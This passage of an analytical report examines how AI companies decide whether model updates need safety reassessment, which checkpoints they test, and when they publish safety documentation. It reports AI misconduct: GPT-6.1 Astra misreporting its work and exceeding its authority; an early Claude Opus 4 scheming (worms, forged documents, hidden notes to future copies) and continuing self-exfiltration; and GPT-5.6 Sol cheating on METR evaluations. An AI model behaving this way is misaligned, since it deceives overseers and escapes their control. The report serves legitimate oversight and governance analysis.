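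OpenAI's and Google's rules give different results for update 5. Both treat closeness to a threshold as important, but Google's also require a material gain. When full assessments are more frequent, the gain since the last one is smaller, so a model can more easily cross the threshold on a step that looks immaterial. Google could avoid this by always running its lightweight danger tests on a model near a threshold, whatever the size of the gain.

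OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests give different results again at update 6. OpenAI's test no longer triggers a reassessment once a Safeguards Report covers the High level, but Anthropic's old test triggered one at every fourfold rise, whatever safeguards were in place.

The version 3.4 column does not show how much testing the company did, because its trigger applies only to publishing an extra analysis. Until the next Risk Report, only the system cards would show whether the testing was thorough or minimal.

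## Deciding who signs off inside the company

Each company's test depends on a word that someone has to interpret: "significantly" at Anthropic, "plausible" at OpenAI and "material" at Google. Whoever interprets it decides whether the framework applies to an update, but someone else may decide whether the model can ship. If nobody applies the framework to an update, the company can release it without the people who run the framework ever seeing it.

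Suppose a team trains a released model further on programming, and it now finishes noticeably more research tasks without help. The gain is relevant because all three companies track the risk of AI speeding up AI research, but it isn't obvious whether it is large enough to require reassessment. The latest published frameworks assign the decisions as follows.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google, version 3.1 |
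|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the framework applies, in an unclear case | Responsible Scaling Officer, through a general power to interpret the policy | Safety Advisory Group | Nobody named |
| Whether the model may ship | Responsible Scaling Officer, jointly with the chief executive for plans that follow from a Risk Report | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by the group | Nobody named |
| Role of the board | Receives approved Risk Reports; must approve them in one case | Can review and reverse decisions | Not stated |

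### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic does not say who decides whether a model is significantly more capable. The most likely candidate is the Responsible Scaling Officer, a post that has existed since the first version of the policy, according to GovAI. Anthropic makes the officer responsible for "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application" and for approving relevant development and deployment decisions based on the company's risk assessments. For the invented update, one person could therefore conclude that the gain is not significant and also approve the release.

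Risk Reports involve more people. Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and write a draft, and colleagues look for weak methods and missing evidence. The company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The chief executive and the officer then review the report and the feedback, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate, and settle any development or deployment plans that depend on it. Anthropic does not explain what happens if they disagree. Joint approval suggests that either could hold up a report, which would be a real check on the chief executive if the officer were willing to use it.

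The Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees meant to keep Anthropic to its public mission, normally hear about the decision afterwards. The chief executive and the officer must promptly send them the report, the decision and the internal feedback. The Board and the Trust have to approve the report only if marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little danger because other developers' models already pose much the same risk, plays a major role in the decision to go ahead.

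That safeguard is useful, but it applies to Risk Reports. If Anthropic justified a single update between reports by pointing to equally capable rivals, version 3.4 would not clearly require Board approval. Anthropic also does not specify that an off-cycle analysis must go through the same steps as a full report.

The officer and the chief executive propose changes to the policy, and the Board approves them after consulting the Trust. However, the officer can in effect change a rule as loose as "significantly more capable" by interpreting it differently. If the officer came to regard a threefold gain as ordinary, the test would be weaker in practice, but the Board would have had no change to approve.

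### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI is clearer about who decides when it is ambiguous whether the Preparedness Framework covers a model. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders from across the company, makes the final determination, and its chair makes any final decision the group needs.

The hypothetical update would reach the group only if someone thought the case was ambiguous. A team that saw its work as a routine improvement would have no reason to ask. Under the 2023 beta, OpenAI had its Preparedness team run evaluations and send the group regular reports, so the group could also learn of a change that way. Version 2 relies on a report for each covered model, so whether the group learns of a small update depends more on the people who first classify it.

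Once a model is covered, the group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence or recommend stronger protections, and it tries to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone they designate, makes the final decision. Leadership can reject a recommendation or decide without the group taking part, and OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster".

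OpenAI gives the group the last word on whether the framework applies, but gives leadership "all final decisions". Although the more specific rule should probably prevail, the group's final say is less secure than it looks because leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, can reappoint them, and chooses the chair. A chair who kept bringing inconvenient updates under the framework could be replaced within a year without any breach of the rules.

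The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees this process. It can review decisions and demand reports, and the full board can reverse a decision or order a different course. These powers are stronger than any Anthropic promises its board for an ordinary update, but OpenAI does not commit to telling the committee about each coverage decision, so it may not know there is something to review. For its European obligations, OpenAI also has the board of its Irish subsidiary oversee the most serious risks.

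Version 2 includes a fast track, meant for rare cases in which a severe risk develops rapidly rather than for speeding up releases. One example is a sudden change in what OpenAI understands about a model's safety. The group then handles the report urgently, and its chair coordinates an immediate response with leadership. Such a situation arose in August 2026, when OpenAI announced its concern about Astra's hacking abilities a day after reaching that conclusion from its tests.

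OpenAI has no equivalent fast track for a product launch, but it hardly needs one because leadership can decide without the group if the group is too slow.

### What Google leaves out

Google has published the least about who decides. In version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, it added a governance section stating that it allocates responsibilities across the organisation and has escalation procedures. The paper *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* objects that Google does not specify who is responsible for which decisions, who can block a deployment or what happens when teams disagree.

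At Google, the hypothetical update would go through the short check on material changes. If that led to a full assessment, the process would end with a "risk acceptance determination", the last of five steps. In describing these steps, Google doesn't say who makes either decision. Its rule on trusted testers requires a governance function to accept the remaining risk, but an outsider can't tell from this who was accountable for a particular release.

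On 12 February 2026, when version 3.0 was in force, Google released a new version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for Gemini 3. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety commitments, asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. According to the group's own account, Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a spokesperson replied that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson said that Google had also run extra safety evaluations and that these supported the launch.

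Gemini 3.1 Pro followed seven days later, and this time Google published a model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, which is plausible but unproven. Someone at Google decided that a mode with more than twice its predecessor's score could launch without a newly published evaluation, and a spokesperson explained the reasoning to outsiders in two parts.

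### How staff can object

An employee may be the only person able to notice before release that an update has been wrongly classified. Anthropic has the most detailed arrangements for reporting such concerns. Staff can report a possible breach anonymously or under their own names, and can choose between recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If a report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a Board member, because a complaint about an update judged to be small might otherwise go to the officer who made that judgement.

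Anthropic promises to investigate promptly and to protect people who report. It updates the Board every quarter on all such reports, substantiated or not, and promptly notifies the Board of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. It may also choose to tell the public. It also promises not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns.

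Any OpenAI employee can use the company's Raising Concerns Policy to report a possible violation or a concern about how the company applies its framework. OpenAI says it will track and investigate these concerns and correct the problems it confirms. Employees can also request a summary of test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. Google's framework mentions escalation, but the review of version 3.1 found no explanation of how it works.

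All of these channels depend on staff knowing that someone made a decision. OpenAI documents the reports that go to its Safety Advisory Group and the group's reasoning, but an update that never goes to the group produces neither. Anthropic shares minimally redacted Risk Reports with all regular-clearance staff. Since July 2026, it has promised the fully unredacted version to at least 200 employees rather than to all of those staff, because some information is too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company. This is a reasonable security measure, but it means fewer people can compare the company's full reasoning with what they see at work.

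### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Among other things, Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses a model at that level internally on a large scale. A misaligned model is one that might deceive or sabotage its developers. The Midas Project complained that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without those safeguards.

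Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI rejected the complaint. OpenAI said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long operation without human direction. It relied on proxy tests and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, to judge that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have this ability. OpenAI also said it was confident it had complied with California's law, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

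OpenAI's reading has some support in the text. Version 2 uses the words "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy in a passage on how a model with strong hacking skills could get around the company's own controls. But that passage describes the risk, and the list of required safeguards beside it does not include long-range autonomy as a condition.

Another passage, in an appendix, is harder for OpenAI to explain. It lists claims the company could make to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are good enough. One is that the model cannot act autonomously, with a test of long-range autonomy as the suggested evidence. On this reading, the requirement still applies to a model that lacks autonomy, and OpenAI can meet it by demonstrating that lack.

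OpenAI would have struggled to provide that demonstration. In the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust evaluations or thresholds for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a test of work at a computer's command line. The other evidence in the card is mixed:

- The model completed 80% of a set of simulated network attacks, up from 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex, and OpenAI wrote that its behaviour suggested better long-horizon autonomy.
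- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it still making meaningful progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours.
- It solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a test of multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints, run by the security company Irregular.

OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model and saw signs that the model's tendency towards misalignment was low. However, the monitoring took place after the fact, and OpenAI conceded that it would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal risks. If the requirement applied, this monitoring did not meet it.

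The critics have the better reading of the text. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote of the wording, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me", and Gallagher reports that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. The release was not necessarily dangerous, since OpenAI may have been right about the model's limits. The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

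The dispute also exposed a gap in OpenAI's rules on who decides what. The disagreement was about what the framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex, which nobody doubted it covered. The Safety Advisory Group has the final say on whether the framework covers a model, and it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, but OpenAI does not expressly give anyone the power to settle what the framework requires. At Anthropic, the question would have gone to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

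Version 2 of the framework has an amendment procedure in which the group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation. OpenAI instead published what it had intended the rules to mean in the system card of the model whose release depended on that interpretation. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rules before the release. This is the strongest part of its complaint because it holds even if OpenAI's reading is correct. OpenAI promised to make the point explicit in later versions, but ten months later version 2 was still the latest. Fortune (2026) reported in July that some experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards.

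### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. Zeff (2026) described the model as better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help (*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Wall Street Journal).

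Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model had become worse in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also exceeded its authority by continuing tasks without asking permission and sometimes using external tools and services when that might be unsafe. OpenAI decided to work on the safety of later, more capable models instead.

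A test of capability alone would not have stopped this release, because OpenAI had already put Astra at its highest level for cybersecurity and judged its safeguards sufficient. Version 2 does allow behaviour to be considered, because the Safety Advisory Group also judges whether the safeguards are adequate. OpenAI names lying to users and trying to escape a container as evidence against the claim that a model reliably follows instructions. If the case for releasing Astra relied on that claim, GPT-6.1's results would have weakened it. OpenAI had also introduced a separate barrier outside the framework, which its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes as "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" for Astra and similar models.

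Under version 2 of OpenAI's framework, the final decision belonged to Sam Altman, the chief executive, or a delegate. If the Safety Advisory Group advised against release, leadership accepted the advice. If leadership acted before the group gave advice, it used a power the framework gives it. Either way, OpenAI gave up a planned launch at an expensive time. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had reported in August that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public.

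This is good evidence that people inside OpenAI can stop a model, but weaker evidence that they would stop one that customers wanted badly. An agent that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions is a poor product as well as a risky one, so OpenAI's commercial and safety interests partly aligned. The case also provides little evidence about who decides whether the framework applies, because OpenAI was unlikely to treat its new flagship model as a minor update.

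### Knowledge and conflict of interest

Gallagher argues that the company with the most to gain from a release should not also define what is safe enough and judge whether it has met that standard. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first policy, said that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because crossing a threshold could have forced the company to slow down while competitors carried on. He did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result, but the same pressure applies when a company decides whether an update is small. Calling it small avoids the question of whether the model has crossed a threshold, and attracts less attention than a disputed test result.

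In 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors and computing suppliers who pay for training would not tolerate limits on returns. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause, which supports that prediction, but OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra counts against the strongest form of it.

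The argument for leaving the decision to insiders is that developers understand their systems better than anyone else and that conventional regulation has not kept pace. Dean Ball, a policy writer whom Gallagher cites, thinks the technology is changing too quickly for policymakers to set the best standards. The GPT-6.1 Astra case supports this argument, because OpenAI's researchers found the regressions by testing a model that the public had never used.

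The argument from expertise is much weaker for GPT-5.3-Codex. People outside OpenAI could read the disputed sentence as well as anyone inside, and the insiders had no reliable test of whether the model had long-range autonomy. Expertise is a good reason to let a company's staff measure a model and explain the results, but it gives management little basis for deciding what the company's published promises mean. Some outside evaluators also now have access to unreleased models, so insiders know less that outsiders don't than they used to.

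Gallagher's preferred model is financial accounting, in which an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. Gallagher also warns that auditors add little if a company writes rules that are easy to pass. Building such an institution for AI would take years, too late to help with a decision about next month's update.

A smaller change would help in the meantime. OpenAI's Board could appoint the chair of the Safety Advisory Group for a fixed term, and Anthropic's Trust could do the same for the Responsible Scaling Officer. The companies would lose no expertise, because the same people could still run the tests and read the results. But the person deciding whether an update is large enough to reassess would no longer owe the job to the executive who wants to release it.

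## Choosing which version of the model to test

The test results used to approve an update usually include some from a version of the model that customers never receive. This is often reasonable, because the versions may barely differ, but the company then has to show that those results also hold for the version it releases. OpenAI and Anthropic both drew criticism over this in 2024 and 2025.

### Why the tested version differs from the release

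Thorough testing often takes longer than the time between the last training step and the launch. METR spent 15 days testing OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, according to the system card that OpenAI (2025) published on 16 April. For o1, outside experts tested successive checkpoints from October 2024 until early December, and OpenAI released the model on 5 December. Developers keep training during such tests, partly to fix the problems that testers find.

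Companies also run many tests of dangerous abilities on variants that rarely refuse, which OpenAI and Anthropic call "helpful-only". OpenAI asked o3 and o4-mini long questions about the five stages of creating a biological threat. The helpful-only variants scored above 20% at every stage, but the launch candidates, the versions OpenAI was about to release, consistently refused to help with operational planning. Testing only the launch candidates would have shown how well they refused but much less about what they knew, which matters because an attacker may get around the refusals.

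Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a test that asked for detailed instructions for synthesising influenza. In around 2% of the transcripts, even the helpful-only model planned to give a less detailed answer to avoid harm.

### What an earlier checkpoint can show

An earlier checkpoint gives a reasonable estimate of what the final model can do if both come from the same pre-training run and the later training was light. The checkpoint already has most of the final model's knowledge. The estimate can still be too high or too low, because skills do not all improve together during post-training. Anthropic found that some snapshots of its Claude 4 models did better on weapons tests and others on hacking or autonomy.

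Anthropic generally repeated every evaluation on each snapshot, and it gave its decision-makers a report that combined the highest scores any snapshot achieved. This is a good way to avoid underestimating a model, but the combined scores make a poor baseline for the next update, as does the luckiest of several checkpoint scores.

An earlier checkpoint is a much weaker guide to refusals and honesty, because developers work on these until late in training. Anthropic tested whether Opus 4 would follow instructions to run a medical advice app that sold sham products. Early snapshots complied almost every time. Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful instructions of this kind. After it restored the data and made several other changes, the final model complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models.

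Opus 4 would also generally continue copying itself out of Anthropic's servers if it believed that it had already begun. Anthropic added training against this only very late, so the behaviour was still largely present in the released model. An early test would therefore have correctly predicted the released model's behaviour on escape attempts but not on sham medicine, and nobody could have known in advance which result would hold. Behaviour can also get worse between versions, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

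### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI's *o1 System Card*, dated 5 December 2024, originally stated that its evaluations covered the "full family of o1 models" and that scores in production might vary slightly. It did not list which tests OpenAI had run on which checkpoint. Readers were puzzled because o1 sometimes scored lower than o1-preview, the model it replaced. For example, o1 solved 13% of university-level hacking challenges, while o1-preview solved 25%.

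An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon wrote that the company had run the dangerous-capability tests on an earlier checkpoint that did not follow instructions as well. Roon added that the released o1 was better, and that the tests were meant to certify that a model was not dangerous, not to show off its abilities. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Mowshowitz quoted the exchange and objected that this defeated the purpose of the card, because OpenAI had checked a substantially weaker model for dangerous abilities and labelled the results "o1". He asked the company for clarification on 11 December and had received no substantive reply two days later.

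On 19 December OpenAI added a section naming the two checkpoints it had tested. It had tested refusals, jailbreaks and similar behaviour on the version released on 5 December, but external red teaming (attempts by outside experts to provoke harmful behaviour) and the tests under its Preparedness Framework had used a "near-final" checkpoint. OpenAI (2024) described the changes made after that checkpoint as incremental improvements in following formats and instructions, and said it had determined that the earlier results still applied.

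This reasoning has a weakness. OpenAI had said that o1 scored lower than o1-preview on hacking tests largely because o1-preview followed instructions better. If the late training improved o1's instruction-following, the released o1 would probably have scored higher than the version OpenAI tested. The low-risk rating for cybersecurity was probably still right, because closing the gap would only have brought o1 to about the level of o1-preview, which OpenAI had also rated low risk.

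The result on autonomy is less reassuring. METR, which also had an earlier checkpoint, estimated that about 70% of the model's failures on its tasks were likely spurious, such as failing to use the provided tools correctly. A version that followed instructions better might have avoided some of them. Mowshowitz, a close reader, wrongly assumed that METR had tested the full o1.

OpenAI had also launched an improved o1 on 17 December, two days before it added the explanation, and said in a footnote that the card did not cover that version or any later one. Scores published as "o1" therefore come from several models. On PersonQA, a test of facts about people, OpenAI reported 55% accuracy for o1 in December 2024 and 47% in April 2025. In April, it said it was comparing new models with the latest versions of older ones. Some of the drop may be noise, but anyone using o1 as a baseline needs to record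 which version.

OpenAI was clearer with its next reasoning model. Its *o3-mini System Card* named the near-final and launched checkpoints at the outset. OpenAI said that the red teaming and two persuasion studies with human participants had used the near-final checkpoint, and that every other test had used the launched one.

### The testing-time dispute of April 2025

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). GPT-4 was tested for six months, whereas testers of o3 had only days. People involved said that the work was less thorough, that resources were insufficient, and that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

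The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* also reports the criticism that OpenAI had done specialised fine-tuning, which shows how dangerous a model could become in the wrong hands, only on older, less capable models. It adds that a former technical employee called it bad practice to test checkpoints that the company was still developing.

OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI pointed to the efficiency of its automated tests. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* also reported that OpenAI said it still prioritised safety through automated tools and tests on "near final" models. When the publication Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson referred it to the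 Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had just updated. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures had been so compartmentalised that "I could never really tell what we had promised".

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini five days after the Financial Times story, and the system card partly answers the former employee's objection. The company ran automated tests throughout training and a final round on the launch candidates. It gave outside assessors both early checkpoints and the launch candidates, but METR's 15 days of work covered only earlier checkpoints.

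According to TechCrunch, METR said that it had evaluated o3 in a relatively short time, using only simple agent software around the model, and that more effort might have produced higher scores. It added that testing capabilities before deployment "is not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself". METR had even less time with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, when it received an earlier checkpoint a week before the release.

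Both sides had a point, because they were partly describing different kinds of test. OpenAI's answer works for automated tests, which it repeated on the launch candidates. It works less well for slow studies by experts and outsiders, which a final automated round can't repeat. For those studies, the answer depends on how similar the "nearly identical" versions were, and the replies that the press reported did not include a measurement of that.

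Companies have good reason to test checkpoints as well as finished models. METR argued that evaluations after training give outsiders only limited assurance, and suggested testing models during development as well. Early tests gave Anthropic time to fix problems in Opus 4. Companies go wrong when they present an early result as a result for the released model without checking that it still holds.

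Models that share a name can also differ much more. In December 2024 ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of abstract reasoning, tested a preview of o3 that scored 76% with limited computing power and 88% with far more. OpenAI confirmed in April 2025 that the public o3 was a different model from the preview, so the preview's scores could not replace tests of the o3 that customers received.

### Apollo Research and the early Claude Opus 4

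Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, to examine an early snapshot of Opus 4 before its release in May 2025. Apollo looked for scheming, which is when a model secretly pursues goals its developers or users do not share. In its test scenarios, the snapshot tried to write self-propagating worms, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably not have worked and that the model could not cause a catastrophe this way. But the snapshot deceived so often when deception was useful that Apollo wrote, "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally".

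Anthropic published this advice in its system card and replied that Apollo's findings largely matched its own observations and that the increase over the previous Claude model was "highly concerning". Anthropic attributed the findings largely, but not entirely, to the snapshot's excessive obedience to harmful instructions, a problem it had not yet fixed. Most of Apollo's scenarios told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and some contained obviously artificial details.

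Anthropic then released a later version. It admitted that it had no results from the same tests on the final model but, based on similar scenarios in its own automated audits, believed the behaviour was now "roughly in line with other deployed models". In a forum discussion, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, one participant called Anthropic's choice not to hire Apollo again for the final evaluation strange, but thought companies that neither admitted such risks nor tried to reduce them were far worse.

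Apollo tested the released model itself a month later and, with Anthropic's permission, published the comparison on 19 June. Apollo Research's *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025) covers seven tasks in two settings:

- When Apollo gave the model a goal without further pressure, or no goal at all, the released version schemed about half as often as the early one. It still did so more often than any of Anthropic's Sonnet models.
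- When Apollo told the model that nothing but its goal mattered, the rate did not change significantly. Four tasks improved and three got worse.

These results only partly support Anthropic's prediction. They also raise doubts about its explanation. If excessive obedience had caused most of the scheming, the fix should have had the clearest effect where the instructions were most forceful, but the improvement came where the pressure was weak. Anthropic might reply that it had trained the model to resist harmful instructions, and that many of Apollo's goals, such as promoting renewable energy, are harmless in themselves. Either way, retesting revealed something that the company's similar scenarios had not settled.

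Apollo became less sure of its advice. It had not known how Anthropic had trained the snapshot or what safeguards the company planned, and it found it hard to extrapolate from simple test scenarios to real use. It said it had meant a "soft recommendation" against deploying that snapshot before further investigation and safety training, and that it still did not know whether the advice had been too cautious. On that reading, Anthropic followed much of the advice, because it investigated the model and trained it further. But at launch it had no evidence from the same tests that the training had worked.

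### Which version outsiders received in 2026

By June 2026, at least one outside evaluator was getting the versions it needed. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version to test (METR, 2026). It also gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's agent software, which should help with unfamiliar tools and weak elicitation, two of the problems METR had described with o1 and o3.

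Having the right checkpoint did not give METR a reliable number. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, judged by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software, for instance by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it counted those attempts:

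| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded, from other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. Choosing which version to test is therefore a separate question from whether the test works.

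The next table sets that case beside the earlier ones.

| Model | Tests on an earlier checkpoint | Tests on the final version or launch candidate |
|---|---|---|
| o1, December 2024 | Preparedness Framework tests, external red teaming, METR's tests | Refusals, jailbreaks, monitoring of the model's reasoning, multilingual tests |
| o3-mini, January 2025 | Red teaming, two persuasion studies | Everything else |
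| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | Automated tests during training, METR's tests | Final round of automated tests |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Apollo's scheming tests, Anthropic's own tests | Anthropic's own tests, generally repeated |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | | METR's tests |

### Retesting, comparing or disclosing

A developer that has results from an earlier checkpoint can retest the final version, briefly test whether the two versions are equivalent, or publish the difference and let readers judge.

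Retesting gives the best evidence, but the developer has to stop training first, and has to test again if it then trains the model further to fix a fault. Automated tests are easy to repeat, and OpenAI repeated them for o3 even on a schedule that its critics called rushed. Refusals and honesty need retesting every time, on the version that customers will use and with its real standing instructions and filters.

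Such tests can still need many requests, because dangerous answers are rare. If a model gives no harmful answers to *n* independent requests, the 95% upper limit on its true failure rate is roughly 3/*n*. A company therefore needs about 600 representative requests without a single failure to show that a release fails less than 0.5% of the time. The test doesn't measure how the model responds to unusual attacks that the requests leave out.

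Equivalence testing suits results that are too slow to reproduce, such as a laboratory study. The developer runs the same quick tests on the checkpoint and the release, and keeps the slow result if the quick ones show that little has changed. This takes four steps:

1. Choose automated tests that track the ability the slow study measured.
2. Decide, before seeing any scores, how large a gain would cast doubt on the old result. The limit should be tight if the checkpoint was close to a capability threshold.
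3. Give both versions the same tasks under the same conditions. If the slow study used a helpful-only variant, make one from the release too, or its refusals will hide any gain.
4. Keep the old result only if the data rule out a gain as large as the limit.

Suppose that a company sets the limit at five percentage points and uses 400 tasks. The release alone solves 6% of them and the checkpoint alone solves 4%, so the net gain is two points. The standard error is:

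√((0.06 + 0.04 − 0.02²) / 400) ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points

The upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is 2 + 1.645 × 1.6, or about 4.6 points. This is below the limit, so the old result stands. If the company had seen the same percentages on only 200 tasks, the upper end would be about 5.7 points and the company would have to repeat the slow study.

OpenAI's finding that o1's earlier results were "applicable" would have been more convincing with figures like these. The method works less well for behaviour, because a substitute test can miss the effects of small changes in training. Anthropic similarly used its own audits to predict how the final Opus 4 would behave in Apollo's scenarios, and the prediction was only partly right.

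If a developer does neither, it should at least publish the difference. This lets readers discount a result, though it does not make the model safer. The o3-mini card is a good example because OpenAI named both checkpoints, described what had changed and listed the tests that used the older one. Outside evaluators can do the same. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a dated list of its assessments, records that Apollo tested an early snapshot of Opus 4.

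A useful statement would also give the date of each checkpoint, the kind of training done between them, and both checkpoints' scores on at least one common test. It should appear with the release, because customers had been using o1 for two weeks before OpenAI explained which version it had tested.

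## Publishing the safety documentation when the model ships

OpenAI published a system card for o1 on launch day, but took two weeks to explain which version it had tested. In several later cases, a company released a model with no safety document, or published one weeks afterwards, and justified this with a label such as "experimental" or "not a frontier model". For outsiders, such a label has much the same effect as a decision that an update is too small to reassess, because either way they get no new evidence.

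### The voluntary pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers voluntarily committed at the White House to publish a report on every major public release more powerful than the state of the art at the time. The reports should cover safety evaluations, significant limitations, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, according to the text quoted in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025).

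Comparing each release with the state of the art makes a company's duty to publish depend on what its competitors have released. When Google launched Gemini 4 Carbon in October 2026, Artificial Analysis scored it at 59 on its index, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for GPT-6 Astra (Franzen, 2026, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*). By that measure, the pledge covered Carbon. If a rival had released a model scoring 60 the day before, Google would not have had to publish a report on Carbon. A company that always stayed slightly behind the leader would never have to publish a report under the pledge.

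Google also signed up to a G7 code of conduct in October 2023, promising to report publicly on its advanced systems' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. In May 2024, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic joined the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Signatories promised to tell the public how they assess and manage risks, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They also promised to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments take part in their assessments.

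None of these pledges sets a deadline for a particular model's report. Critics assume that the report should accompany the release, and the White House text partly supports them. It calls for the results of tests of a model's "fitness for deployment", which a careful company would have before deploying the model.

### What the companies' frameworks commit them to publish

| Framework | Which models | What the company will publish or share | When |
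|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Public models it finds significantly more capable | Risk analysis | On public release |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | All public models | Risk Report | Every three to six months |
| OpenAI, version 2 | "Major deployments" | Scope of testing, results in each Tracked Category, reasons for deploying, and safeguards if the model is beyond High | No date |
| Google, version 3.1 | Models at a critical level that pose an unmitigated and material risk to public safety | Information for government authorities | No date |

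OpenAI does not define the "major" deployments for which it commits to publishing test results. Its duty to test applies to a different category, covered deployments. Read literally, these rules would let OpenAI test an incremental update, find it just below the High level and publish nothing. OpenAI has also committed to publishing its findings with each frontier release, which sets the timing, but it does not define "frontier" either. It can redact or summarise what it publishes to protect safety or intellectual property.

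Google's framework does not commit it to publishing a model card. Under it, Google DeepMind "aims" to tell governments about the most worrying models and may consider telling other organisations. In practice, Google publishes cards for most models and long reports for a few. Publishing a card late probably does not breach the framework, so critics have to rely on the pledges of 2023 and 2024 unless one of the newer laws applies.

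### Deep Research and its system card

OpenAI launched Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports, on 2 February 2025 and published its system card 23 days later, on 25 February. Nolan and Kahn treated the delay as part of a wider failure by AI companies to make their safety reporting keep up with their releases. They did not report an explanation from OpenAI.

At first, only subscribers to OpenAI's most expensive consumer plan could use the agent, and OpenAI published the card on the day it opened the agent to cheaper plans. The limited first release is a possible defence of the delay, but those subscribers could use all of the agent's abilities. Anyone could become one by paying the higher price, which limited the number of users but involved no check on who they were.

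### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro caused the best-documented dispute of this kind. Most of the dates below come from *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a background paper by PauseAI, which campaigned against Google over the release. Press reports agree with the main dates.

- **25 March 2025:** Google let anyone use Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental free of charge and published nothing about safety testing. It advertised that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins".
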